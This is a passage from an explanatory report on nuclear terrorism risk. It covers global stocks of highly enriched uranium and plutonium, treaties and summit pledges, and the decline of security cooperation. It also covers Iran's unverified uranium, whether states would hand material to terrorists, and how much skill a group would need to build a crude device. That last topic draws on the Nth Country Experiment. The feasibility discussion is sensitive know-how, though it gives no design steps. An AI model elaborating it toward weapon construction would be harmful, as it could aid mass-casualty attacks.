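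The work is unfinished. Bunn counted about 130 research reactors still using HEU in 2009, and the National Academies counted about 85 facilities in 2024, 56 of them in Russia. The two figures may not cover exactly the same types of facility. Russia no longer takes part in the programme that returned its fuel. American plans from 2016 would have left tonnes of US-origin HEU in Europe, partly because the replacement fuels for some high-performance reactors were many years late. South Africa and Belarus each have hundreds of kilograms of HEU they do not need, and political disputes have blocked its removal.

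The United States has also weakened its case against civilian HEU by funding a small experimental reactor in Idaho that will run on it. The National Academies describe the reactor as the first new civilian use of HEU anywhere in more than ten years. It will use fuel left over from an older reactor, which saves money. Nobody in government formally reviewed how the project would affect American efforts to persuade other countries to give up HEU.

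### What governments have promised

No treaty specifies how strong a fence must be or how many guards a store needs. The original Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, from 1980, required protection mainly during international transport. A 2005 amendment extended it to domestic use, storage and transport, and to sabotage. The amendment came into force in May 2016, eighteen years after governments first proposed it. Countries that have joined it must set up a protection system with laws and a regulator. They must also apply twelve principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable", including layered defence, staff security culture and a regulator that is independent of the bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. The convention is the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, but it excludes military material, and about nine-tenths of the world's HEU is in weapons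 or available for them.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, whether or not the country has signed any treaty, and makes no exception for military stocks. The Council adopted it in April 2004, after the discovery of A. Q. Khan's network. William Tobey, who co-wrote the 2016 Harvard report, wrote the resolution's first draft as a White House official. It requires each state to make it a crime to help non-state groups get nuclear weapons, and to provide "appropriate effective" security for any weapons and related materials it holds. The resolution does not define that phrase, though Bunn has argued that it could be the basis for a common minimum standard. A committee collects reports from governments but cannot penalise those that do little.

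The IAEA's guidance in INFCIRC/225, last revised in 2011, is the most detailed of the documents but is not binding by itself.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Covers military material? | What it leaves to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended convention (2005) | Its members | No | How strong protection must be |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Yes | What counts as "appropriate effective" |
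| INFCIRC/225 (revised 2011) | Nobody, unless another agreement or law adopts it | No, unless a state chooses to apply it | Whether to follow it |
| Summit pledges (2010–2016) | Nobody | Only if a state offers | Whether to promise, and whether to deliver |

The Nuclear Security Summits were an attempt to move faster than treaties allow. In April 2009, President Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and in 2010 he invited leaders from 47 countries to Washington. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, when Russia stayed away. Leaders made individual promises, such as giving up their last HEU, and smaller groups signed joint statements with commitments that some other participants would not accept. In 2014, 35 states promised to meet the aims of the IAEA's security recommendations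 and to accept regular reviews of their arrangements. China and India joined them in 2016, but Russia and Pakistan did not join.

Eighteen of the 32 entries in the table date from 2009 to 2016, the years of Obama's presidency. The summits probably deserve some of the credit because they gave officials a deadline and leaders something to announce, but the removals also relied heavily on American money and staff, and several were already under way. The pace varied during those years. The Express Tribune's *World must do more to curb nuclear terror threat* quotes NTI's finding that seven countries eliminated their material in the two years before its 2014 index, but only Uzbekistan did so in the next two. The National Academies list four countries for 2015. NTI ignores stocks of less than a kilogram, which may explain part of the difference.

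Countries kept their promises to report on their material less well than their promises to remove it. At the 2016 summit, the United States and nearly two dozen other countries pledged to reduce civilian HEU and report how much they had. The National Academies found that only two had published the figures. Bunn and colleagues described the whole framework as a patchwork, with no agreed level of security and no way to check whether countries had met it. By comparison, arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union often included inspections of missiles, which were more sensitive than university reactors.

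### Did the programmes lower the risk?

Nearly all the published results count work done, such as sites upgraded, reactors converted and countries cleared. None measures how many thefts the work prevented. A favourable sign is that no government has reported a seizure of kilograms of HEU or plutonium since 1994. But the large seizures stopped before Americans and Russians had completed most of the upgrades in Russia, and better wages, a recovering economy and a stronger Russian security service could explain much of the improvement. The 1998 attempt to steal 18.5 kilograms shows that insiders were still interested in theft, and the programmes may have kept thefts rare afterwards. Their effect is difficult to separate from that of Russia's recovery because both happened at about the same time.

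The evidence for removal is better because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how thieves respond to guards. Libya gave up its last HEU in 2009, two years before its civil war, and Ukraine gave up its last in 2012, two years before Russia first invaded. Nobody chose those dates because they foresaw the wars. The material would otherwise have been in a conflict zone in both countries, so removing it proved more useful than anyone would have estimated beforehand.

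The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack is very weak evidence that the programmes worked, because there might have been no attack without them. In Bunn's 2006 model, better security lowers the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack from 29% to 14%. The chance of a decade without an attack is therefore 71% if the programmes achieved nothing and 86% if they achieved what he assumed. After ten years without an attack, someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should be about 55% confident that the programmes had worked, and after twenty years, 59% confident. If the true risk was a tenth of Bunn's estimate, the absence of an attack would be almost no evidence either way.

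The same arithmetic means that the absence of an attack is not evidence of waste either. Whether the money was well spent depends on the risk beforehand, so the disagreement between Bunn and Mueller matters a great deal. Suppose a decade of programmes costs $10 billion and reduces the risk as in Bunn's example, and that an attack would kill 100,000 people.

| Assumed risk without the programmes | Expected deaths prevented per decade | Cost per death prevented |
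|---|---|---|
| Bunn's example, 29% per decade | 15,000 | About $700,000 |
| One-tenth of Bunn's yearly rate, 3.3% per decade | About 1,800 | About $6 million |
| Mueller's even odds at twenty barriers, six attempts per decade | Fewer than one | Over $10 billion |

US regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million. By that standard, the programmes are a bargain on Bunn's numbers and still worthwhile if he overestimated the risk tenfold, even before counting economic damage. They are a waste on Mueller's numbers, but his figure depends heavily on how he divided the plot into barriers, so it is a poor reason to cancel them. The case is still sensitive to cost. If the risk is a tenth of Bunn's estimate, as in the middle row, a new set of upgrades that cost the same $10 billion but achieved a quarter as much would cost over $20 million per prevented death.

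The overall risk can also rise while security improves. Bunn and colleagues concluded in March 2016 that security had improved modestly in the previous two years, but that the risk of nuclear terrorism might have risen because the Islamic State had become much stronger. They based this judgement on the group's capability, as they saw no public evidence that it was making a focused nuclear effort. The group lost most of its territory over the next two years, and nuclear security had little to do with either its rise or its decline.

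There is strong evidence that the programmes made theft harder, but almost none that they prevented an attack. In the early 1990s people could walk out of Russian sites with kilograms of HEU, so getting material was then less of an obstacle than specialists now say it is. If it is the main obstacle today, that is partly because governments spent thirty years and many billions of dollars making material harder to get, and they could let that obstacle weaken again.

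### The reversal

The decline began well before the latest political disputes. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it ended most of its joint nuclear security work with the United States. Bunn and colleagues warned that nuclear security in Russia might erode without this work, especially as Russia was cutting its nuclear agency's budget by 10%. They also noted that the US government had been reducing the money it offered other countries for nuclear security. The end of the summits in 2016 removed the regular deadline.

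The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, another joint body, stopped work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Russia had founded it in 2006, and it had grown to 89 members that trained and held exercises together. According to NTI, a successor led by the United States and Romania has 63 members, which do not include Russia, China or India. These three countries hold more than half of the world's HEU.

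The world's stock of HEU is still falling slowly, but its stock of separated plutonium is rising. The National Academies found that civilian plutonium stocks grew to 371 tonnes, an increase of 51 tonnes in ten years, more than 17 of them after 2020. That growth is seven times the weight of all the material that the removal programmes took out of more than 100 facilities. Most of the increase comes from countries that reprocess spent fuel faster than they can use the plutonium. NTI's 2023 index listed eight countries that had added to their weapons-usable stocks in three years: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

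The risk of theft has grown less than the tonnage of civil plutonium, since most of the added material is at a few large sites with armed guards. Britain, which has the largest civil stock, decided in January 2025 to immobilise its plutonium in a form suitable for burial, although the work will take decades. Military policy is moving away from disposal. France has said it will make new warheads, as needed, from material it removed from older weapons in the 1990s, the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports. India and Pakistan are still producing plutonium for weapons, and Israel is believed to be doing so too. No international programme has ever been dedicated to reducing or consolidating military stocks outside the former Soviet Union.

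The most systematic public record of the change is the NTI Nuclear Security Index, which has scored countries' nuclear security since 2012. Nunn co-founded NTI, so it is not a neutral judge of whether such programmes matter, but its method and data are public. The 2020 edition found that fewer countries were improving, and by less on average. In 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points. The 2026 edition reports a "dramatic deterioration" in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the material.

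Russia's score fell mainly because it suspended cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States has also suspended some cooperation. Its score fell more than any other country's or area's has between two editions, and the biggest cause was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence. The commission licenses civilian nuclear plants and sets their security rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

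The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to run mock attacks on nuclear power plants itself, but in 2026 it voted to observe exercises run by the plants instead. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, the Union of Concerned Scientists compares the new exercises to professional wrestling and says the industry had lobbied for the change for years. The same group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects to a 250-page proposal from June that would relax other security rules. The group has long criticised the industry, and the June proposal is not yet a final rule.

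These changes matter more for sabotage than for theft. American power plants run on low-enriched uranium, and nearly all US HEU and separated plutonium is at Department of Energy and military sites, which the commission does not regulate. A record fall in the US score therefore does not mean that American HEU has become much easier to steal. The index uses public sources to measure laws, institutions and commitments, and outsiders cannot assess the guards at a warhead plant. A weak regulator is still a bad sign, because the United States spent decades telling other countries to have a strong one.

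Elsewhere, progress has mostly slowed or stopped. Forty-seven countries have not ratified the amended convention. Only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require a yearly cybersecurity assessment, and no country has added a requirement for joint exercises with outside police or soldiers since 2023. But NTI names 12 countries that have kept improving their own security and helping others. It sees the convention's 2027 review conference as a chance for more governments to join. It also recommends downblending surplus HEU and burying spent fuel without reprocessing it. An earlier NTI proposal, *Cooperative Risk Management and Reduction*, would rebuild the Nunn-Lugar approach for a world in which Russia and the United States no longer lead together. The 12 countries still improving security could do much of this, but they can't secure Russian or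 American stocks.

### Surplus plutonium for reactor companies

The United States is also changing what it does with plutonium it no longer wants for weapons. In May 2025 Trump halted the programme that diluted surplus plutonium and buried it in New Mexico, except where the government has legal obligations to South Carolina. The Department of Energy (2026) now proposes to offer nearly 20 tonnes to companies for reactor fuel or research. On 27 May 2026 it began negotiations with Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. The companies would pay to design, build, run and dismantle the plants that process the plutonium, and each must submit plans for security and safeguards.

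The department describes the plutonium as an energy asset that has so far cost taxpayers billions. There is also a security argument for the plan, because any plutonium left after use in a reactor is in spent fuel and hard to steal. Russia and the United States both chose this route in 2000. But the companies first need working plants and reactors. Kovac (2026) notes in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that the United States has no reactors of the type that use weapons-grade plutonium in mixed-oxide fuel.

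Until such reactors exist, the plan would increase the number of places, journeys and people involved, which is the opposite of consolidation. Processing also makes plutonium harder to account for. A guard can count sealed containers, but a fuel plant handles powders and leaves residues in its equipment, so its accounts always have some measurement error. An error of 0.1% on 20 tonnes is 20 kilograms, ten times the Category I threshold. Large reprocessing plants in France and Britain have had this problem for decades, and they have experienced staff and government backing. Most of the five American companies are young and have never handled plutonium on this scale.

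Much therefore depends on who supervises them. The Department of Energy promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and strict independent oversight. But Edwin Lyman, one of the physicists who raised the alarm about HALEU, says in Wilkins (2025), *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*, that he would worry less if he could trust the government to impose the right standards. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used to chair Oklo. *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that in September 2026 lawyers for two watchdog groups and a resident near the Savannah River nuclear site demanded the public environmental review that they say federal law requires before any of the plutonium changes hands.

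## When a state loses control of its stock or gives material away

Guards, inventory records and staff vetting protect fissile material only while a government can run them and wants them to work. A collapsing government loses that ability, and one that secretly supplies terrorists does not want those controls to stop it. In the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, Robert Litwak argues that a terrorist group can get a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, only through what a state does or fails to do.

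A state's collapse is more dangerous than an ordinary lapse in security because it can make several steps of a plot easier at once. A thief at a badly guarded laboratory still has to avoid the police, the border service and the intelligence agencies, but in a collapsing state all of them may stop working at about the same time. The invented plot had a 0.02 chance of getting material and a 0.3 chance of then building a device. If a collapse raised the first chance to 0.2, the expected number of attacks would be ten times the original number. If it also raised the second to 0.45, by giving the group a safe place to work and unemployed scientists to hire, the expected number would be fifteen times the original.

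Sukhumi and Tuwaitha are two small precedents. In the early 1990s, the war over Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, cut off a physics institute in Sukhumi from outside control. When Russian specialists got inside in 1997, its HEU was gone, and estimates of the loss range from about 0.7 to 2 kilograms. In April 2003, looters stripped the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad soon after American troops arrived. Many tipped out natural uranium to use the drums for storing water. Iraq had no HEU left to loot because inspectors had removed it about a decade earlier. The Sukhumi loss is more worrying because for years nobody outside could tell that the uranium was gone.

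### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran's government has survived two wars and a wave of mass protests since June 2025, but nobody outside the country can account for its HEU. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The stock is less than 0.04% of the world's HEU, but almost sixty times the amount in all the best-known seizures since 1992 combined.

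| Date | Event | Effect on outside knowledge of the uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Inspectors leave |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo how to resume inspections | Little, as Iran ends the agreement in November |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The IAEA stops the inspections it had resumed at undamaged sites |
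| 1–3 June 2026 | The IAEA inspects the Bushehr power station | None, as the HEU is elsewhere |
| 17 June 2026 | The United States and Iran sign a memorandum | Promise of supervised dilution |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the UN Security Council | No new access |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports again | Still no access to any bombed site |

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave the best public estimate of the uranium's location on 9 March 2026, when he estimated that a little over 200 kilograms was in tunnels at Isfahan. Kelsey Davenport, who directs nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, writes in the association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) that the rest may still be at the bombed enrichment plants, the strikes may have destroyed some of it, or Iran may have moved it. Three days into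 the 2025 war, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken special measures to protect its nuclear material. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western governments believe that most of the stock survived.

Iranian officials may know where every container of uranium is, so the IAEA's ignorance is not evidence that Iran has lost control. Inspectors never guarded the uranium, but they did provide an outside check. Without it, a theft could go unnoticed abroad, or Iran could hide uranium and claim it was stolen.

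The bombing may have made theft harder for now by blocking the way in. Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a former US intelligence analyst, said in January that most of the evidence suggested that HEU was in a tunnel that even the Iranian government could not easily reach. In March, however, US intelligence agencies reportedly believed that Iran could still get to the uranium at Isfahan, though they were confident that they would spot any attempt to move it. Foreign surveillance has partly replaced inspection, but it can cover only the places that the Americans and Israelis know about.

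### The memorandum and the stalemate

Paragraph 8 of the June memorandum (Axios, *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding*, 2026) commits the United States and Iran to settle what happens to Iran's enriched uranium, with "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision as the minimum. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* points out that the memorandum required Iran only to keep its nuclear programme as it was until a final agreement. By contrast, the interim deal that preceded the 2015 agreement required Iran to immediately dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20%.

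Fighting resumed about two weeks after the two sides announced the memorandum. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that they also disagreed about what to do with the uranium after diluting it. Trump still appeared to want it shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. Andrea Stricker, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favours a hard line on Iran, told Fortune (2026) that dilution was reversible, and unnecessary if the goal was to export or destroy the material.

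That objection is sound if the worry is an Iranian bomb, because Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again if it kept or rebuilt enough centrifuges. It has little force for terrorism, because a terrorist group could not enrich the uranium itself. Shipping the diluted uranium abroad would therefore do a lot to delay an Iranian weapon but add little protection against terrorists stealing material for a bomb. For terrorism, the final enrichment level matters more than the location. If Kemp, Lyman and their co-authors are right about HALEU, uranium diluted to just under 20% would meet the legal definition of low-enriched uranium but still be worth stealing to make a bomb.

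Nobody has reported any dilution so far. In September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the council as unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any measure. Iran's president said later that month that his country would accept verification, but only as part of a wider deal.

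The November report added a new worry about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. They still have not seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

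Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were again demanding access by 19 November. Two days later, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the uranium. Iran says it will not send the stock abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

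### How worried to be about theft

In March 2026, ten days into the second war, Davenport judged the risk of nuclear terrorism or a black-market sale to be low. A non-state group would struggle to reach the uranium, she wrote, and was unlikely to have the means to enrich it further and turn it into metal. She thought the risk would rise if the government collapsed or the war caused serious internal instability. Iranian scientists might also sell their expertise.

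David Albright, a former weapons inspector in Iraq who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, was more concerned about theft. *Analysts warn that the Iran crisis carries potential nuclear risks* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes his warning that Iran could "lose the ability to protect its nuclear assets" during internal chaos. He worried most about the HEU, and estimated that the whole stock would fit into about twenty transport cylinders, each light enough for two people to carry.

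Just after the attack of 28 February, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published *Another Nuclear Security Crisis*. The paper warned that political disruption might give thieves an opportunity even if the state did not collapse. It also complained that the US government seemed to have planned for months to encourage the overthrow of Iran's government, with little sign of a plan for securing the uranium afterwards. By contrast, American politicians had prepared for loose Soviet weapons before the Soviet Union ended.

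The Stimson Center's other fear is that Hamas, Hezbollah or the Islamic State might get hold of Iranian centrifuges. This is much less convincing, because even Libya never produced HEU with such equipment. The Islamic State is also an unlikely recipient, since it has bombed Iranian cities.

Davenport and Albright conflict less than they seem to, because Davenport was describing a country with a working government and Albright one without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran's government has a 5% chance of collapsing in a given year, and that the chance of HEU theft that year is 30% if it collapses and 0.5% if it does not. The overall chance of theft is then about 2% a year, and three-quarters of that comes from collapse. Someone could reasonably call 2% low and still think that a collapse would be an emergency.

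They could disagree more seriously about what thieves would do with the uranium. In *Trump May Seize Iran's Nuclear Stockpile*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Joseph Rodgers also fears it might reach non-state groups or rogue military factions, but he thinks a group would still need considerable expertise and scientific equipment. Davenport's reassurance rests partly on the need for further enrichment. This is the weaker half of her argument, because she, Albright and Rodgers all accept that a crude weapon made from 60% uranium is possible in principle. The need to turn the material into metal is a firmer obstacle, and Rodgers notes that Iran itself no longer has the facilities to do so.

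A breakaway military faction would be a more dangerous thief than an outside terrorist group. It might already control the site and know where the uranium was, and it could order scientists to help. Davenport said in January that part of the government or the armed forces might steal the stock to keep the option of building a weapon. Most of the literature on nuclear terrorism concerns small clandestine groups, and its estimates of what a non-state group can do would not apply to a faction with soldiers and laboratories.

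The second war tested some of these fears. The strikes of 28 February killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to a caption in the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The government survived under his son, Mojtaba Khamenei, and nobody has reported a theft of nuclear material. This suggests that a state can lose its leader during a war and still keep control of its nuclear sites. But the lack of reports is poor evidence that nothing is missing, because no inspector has checked and owners elsewhere have often failed to report thefts.

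Rodgers wanted the United States to consider seizing the uranium. He estimated that this might take hundreds of people, or even more than a thousand. Some would break into tunnels in protective suits while others held off Iranian forces. Project Sapphire removed a larger stock from Kazakhstan, but with the Kazakh government's help. Rodgers also feared that if the United States waited, Iran would spread the uranium among more secret sites, making losses more likely. However, the threat of a raid also gives Iran a reason to spread the uranium.

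### The comparison with Pakistan

Specialists worried about Pakistan long before Iran had enough HEU to be a theft concern. According to Litwak, Pakistan was building up its arsenal, using terrorism as an instrument of state policy and facing attempts at infiltration by radical Islamists. It has about 6 tonnes of HEU, nearly fourteen times Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, as well as plutonium and finished warheads. The IAEA does not inspect Pakistan's weapon material, so outsiders would be no more likely to notice a loss there than in Iran.

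But Pakistan's army has kept control of the material through a coup, an insurgency and several political crises over about forty years, with no publicly known theft of HEU. Nuclear security can evidently survive considerable turmoil if the army holds together. The most dangerous collapse in Pakistan would therefore be within the army, through a split or a group of officers who sympathised with militants. A change of civilian government would matter much less.

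### Would a government hand it over?

Terrorists would not need to steal fissile material if a state gave it to them. The fear of such a gift helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and, later, arguments for attacking Iran. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists at Georgetown and Dartmouth, consider it unfounded in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). They reason that a leader who did not fear retaliation could launch a nuclear attack directly, so the only reason to use terrorists would be to stay anonymous. Their argument therefore depends on whether a sponsor could stay anonymous.

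Lieber and Press examined a decade of terrorist incidents and found that investigators had traced 73% of high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators. The figure was 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Investigators found the culprits more often when attacks were deadlier, which Lieber and Press attribute to greater effort by governments.

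Investigators would then have to identify the group's sponsor. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a brief based on the article, Lieber and Press argue that this would be easy. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would entrust such a mission only to a group it had worked with for years. Pakistan, for example, would not stake its survival on Hezbollah, which is Iran's partner. In 2013, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Iran has since joined the list of suspects because of its 60% enriched uranium, but the list is still very short.

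A simple calculation shows how strong this deterrent is. Let *q* be the chance that investigators identify the sponsor, *L* what the leader loses if they do, and *G* what the leader gains if they do not. The transfer is worthwhile only if:

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

The gain has to be more than 32 times the loss when *q* is 0.97, and 2.7 times the loss when *q* is 0.73. The loss would probably include the regime and the leader's life, so it is hard to think of a gain large enough in either case.

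The 97%, however, covers only tracing an attack to a group. For the next step, from group to state, Lieber and Press argue from the small number of sponsors and give no measured rate. If investigators found the sponsor in 80% of the cases in which they had found the group, *q* would be about 0.78 and the gain would have to be 3.5 times the loss, so the conclusion would still hold. Ordinary terrorism may also be a poor guide, because groups often claim responsibility for it and a state planning a nuclear attack would try much harder to hide. But investigators would also search much harder, and nobody knows which of these effects would be larger.

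The argument is weakest for a leader who expects to be overthrown anyway, because *L* is then close to zero. Iran's leaders may have been close to this position in March 2026. Their enemies had killed the supreme leader and hoped the government would fall, and Iran had a long-standing partner in Hezbollah, which Israel was also attacking. No transfer has come to light. This is only modest support for Lieber and Press, since the uranium may have been out of reach and Iran's new leaders may have expected to survive, as they did.

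Deterrence also works only on people who would suffer from the retaliation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) argued, in reply to Lieber and Press, that the danger persists even if governments are unlikely to hand over weapons on purpose. An official who sells material for money may expect to get away with it, and one who shares a group's beliefs may not care what happens to the country. Pakistan maintained that A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology without permission. In August 2001, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists discussed nuclear weapons with Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Terrorists are not known to have obtained fissile material in either case, but threats of retaliation against Pakistan did not prevent either one.

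Even if Lieber and Press are entirely right, the overall risk does not fall by much. In Bunn's 2006 example, removing supply by a state lowers the chance that an attempt yields a weapon or enough material for one from 0.20 to 0.19. Bunn counts supply by rogue officials under theft or the black market.

### Tracing the material to its source

Nuclear forensics is the study of nuclear material or explosion debris to find out where the material came from. Its isotopes can point to a particular reactor, enrichment plant or mine. Many US officials have publicly complained that these methods could not reliably identify the source of a nuclear explosion. Lieber and Press accept that the methods have gaps, but argue that attribution depends mainly on intercepted phone calls, informers, computer surveillance and tips from allies. They want officials to stop talking down American abilities, because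 an enemy who expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter. That is good advice, but it isn't evidence of how well the forensic methods work.

Investigators linked the uranium seized from smugglers in Bulgaria, Paris and Moldova, but they have never publicly named the building it came from. A laboratory can match seized samples to each other, but to name their source it also needs a sample or records from the source itself, which governments seldom share. Stolen Iranian uranium might be easier to recognise than most, because IAEA inspectors worked in Iran's enrichment plants for years, whereas they have never had access to Pakistan's.

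Even a perfect match would not show how the material had left the country. A government that had given uranium away could claim that thieves took it during a war, and if Iran said this, there would be no verified inventory from after June 2025 to check the claim against. Lieber and Press doubt that the victim would wait for proof. In a hypothetical case of theirs, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly, Hezbollah bombs Israel and Israel suspects Iran of supplying the weapons. Lieber and Press find it hard to imagine that doubts would restrain Israel's leaders.

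If they are right, a government could face devastating retaliation for a theft it had not noticed. That gives it a strong reason to guard its uranium well and let outsiders check its accounts. If the state collapsed, though, there might be no government left to threaten.

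## How much skill a group would still need

A group that got enough HEU or plutonium would still have to turn it into a working device. Bunn put the chance of success at 40% in his 2006 model, and Mueller would put it far lower. No non-state group is publicly known to have reached this stage, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from one design experiment, a series of expert assessments, the history of state programmes, and two groups that tried hard but never got the material.

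### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists to design a bomb using only public information. Officials wanted to know how easily another government could do the same. They called such a government the "Nth country" because nobody knew how many would eventually try. The physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had just finished their doctorates and knew almost nothing about weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

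According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use open literature and unclassified computing help but had to avoid any contact with secrets. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no weapons expert could give them a hint by looking surprised. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of labor.

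The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment chose the harder of the two types of bomb the United States dropped in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. They acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test", then toured government agencies with a briefing styled like television news.

It is less clear that the bomb would have worked than most retellings suggest. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, had told them it would have made a bang "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". But two other Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, found that the physicists' predictions disagreed with calculations from the laboratory's own computer programs, and wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The government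 has blacked out the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large the disagreement was.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks it is misleading to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he found no sign in the report that anybody except the physicists themselves expected the design to perform as predicted. Documents that the National Security Archive published later weaken this point somewhat. They show that Frank told briefing audiences the experiment had been a success, and that a State Department official called the design workable. Neither gave a yield, though, and Wellerstein guesses it would be a few kilotons at most.

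A yield that low would have disappointed a government, but a terrorist group might be satisfied with much less. Wellerstein points out that such a group would probably not have attempted so difficult a design. The experiment therefore tested a harder task than the one terrorists would choose, and it covered only designing the bomb on paper.

When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. That standard is less demanding than he made it sound, since thousands of Americans meet it and many other countries train physicists just as good. A terrorist group would find it harder to copy the conditions Dobson and Selden worked in. They had salaries, a technical library, as much time as they needed and no fear of arrest.

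They also never built anything. According to the National Security Archive, their report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device, but Livermore did not ask one to try. Wellerstein thinks making and assembling the parts without anyone getting killed is a separate and much larger job. The experiment also assumed that the Nth country would have its own factories and laboratories. C. R. Henry, who estimated the costs, thought a government's major expense would be producing the plutonium, at about $60 million to build the plants and $10 million a year to run them.

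In the formula used earlier, *b* is the chance that a group with fissile material builds a working device. To do so, the group must design the device, make it and avoid detection in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good team has a 90% chance of producing a sound design, a 50% chance of then making the device and a 50% chance of avoiding detection while it works. Then *b* is about 0.23. If the design were certain to be sound, *b* would rise only to 0.25. So even if Dobson and Selden's design was excellent, most of the uncertainty about *b* remains.

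### Four decades of expert judgement

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which had access to the relevant secret information, judged that a small group could possibly build a crude device without classified documents or much money. "Possibly" here means that nobody could rule the attempt out, not that it would probably succeed.

Ten years later, J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 25 years, re-examined the question with four other veterans of the weapons programme for an international task force on nuclear terrorism. Leventhal and Hoenig (1987), in *Hidden Danger*, report that the task force considered the probability of such an attack low but rising, as terrorists became more determined and technically advanced. Mark and his colleagues concluded that people with no experience of nuclear weapons could build a crude one, provided they met a number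 of requirements. They also cautioned that the team would need knowledge and skills that groups able to hijack a shipment or raid a building do not usually have.

In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Bunn and Wier (2006) call this perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment, partly because its authors held a range of views and had to negotiate the wording. The negotiated text is a good guide to what the experts could all accept, but a poor guide to a group's odds of success, since experts who disagree about those odds can still agree that a group could succeed if certain conditions were met.

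| Year | Who made the judgement | What they thought a group with enough material could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Office of Technology Assessment | A small group "could possibly" build a crude device |
| 1987 | Mark and four colleagues | Newcomers could build one if they met several requirements |
| 1998 | US Department of Defense | Terrorists "can likely" produce one |
| 2001 | US intelligence agencies | A crude bomb was "well within" al-Qaeda's capabilities |
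| 2006 | Bunn and Wier | Few grounds for confidence that a highly capable group would fail |

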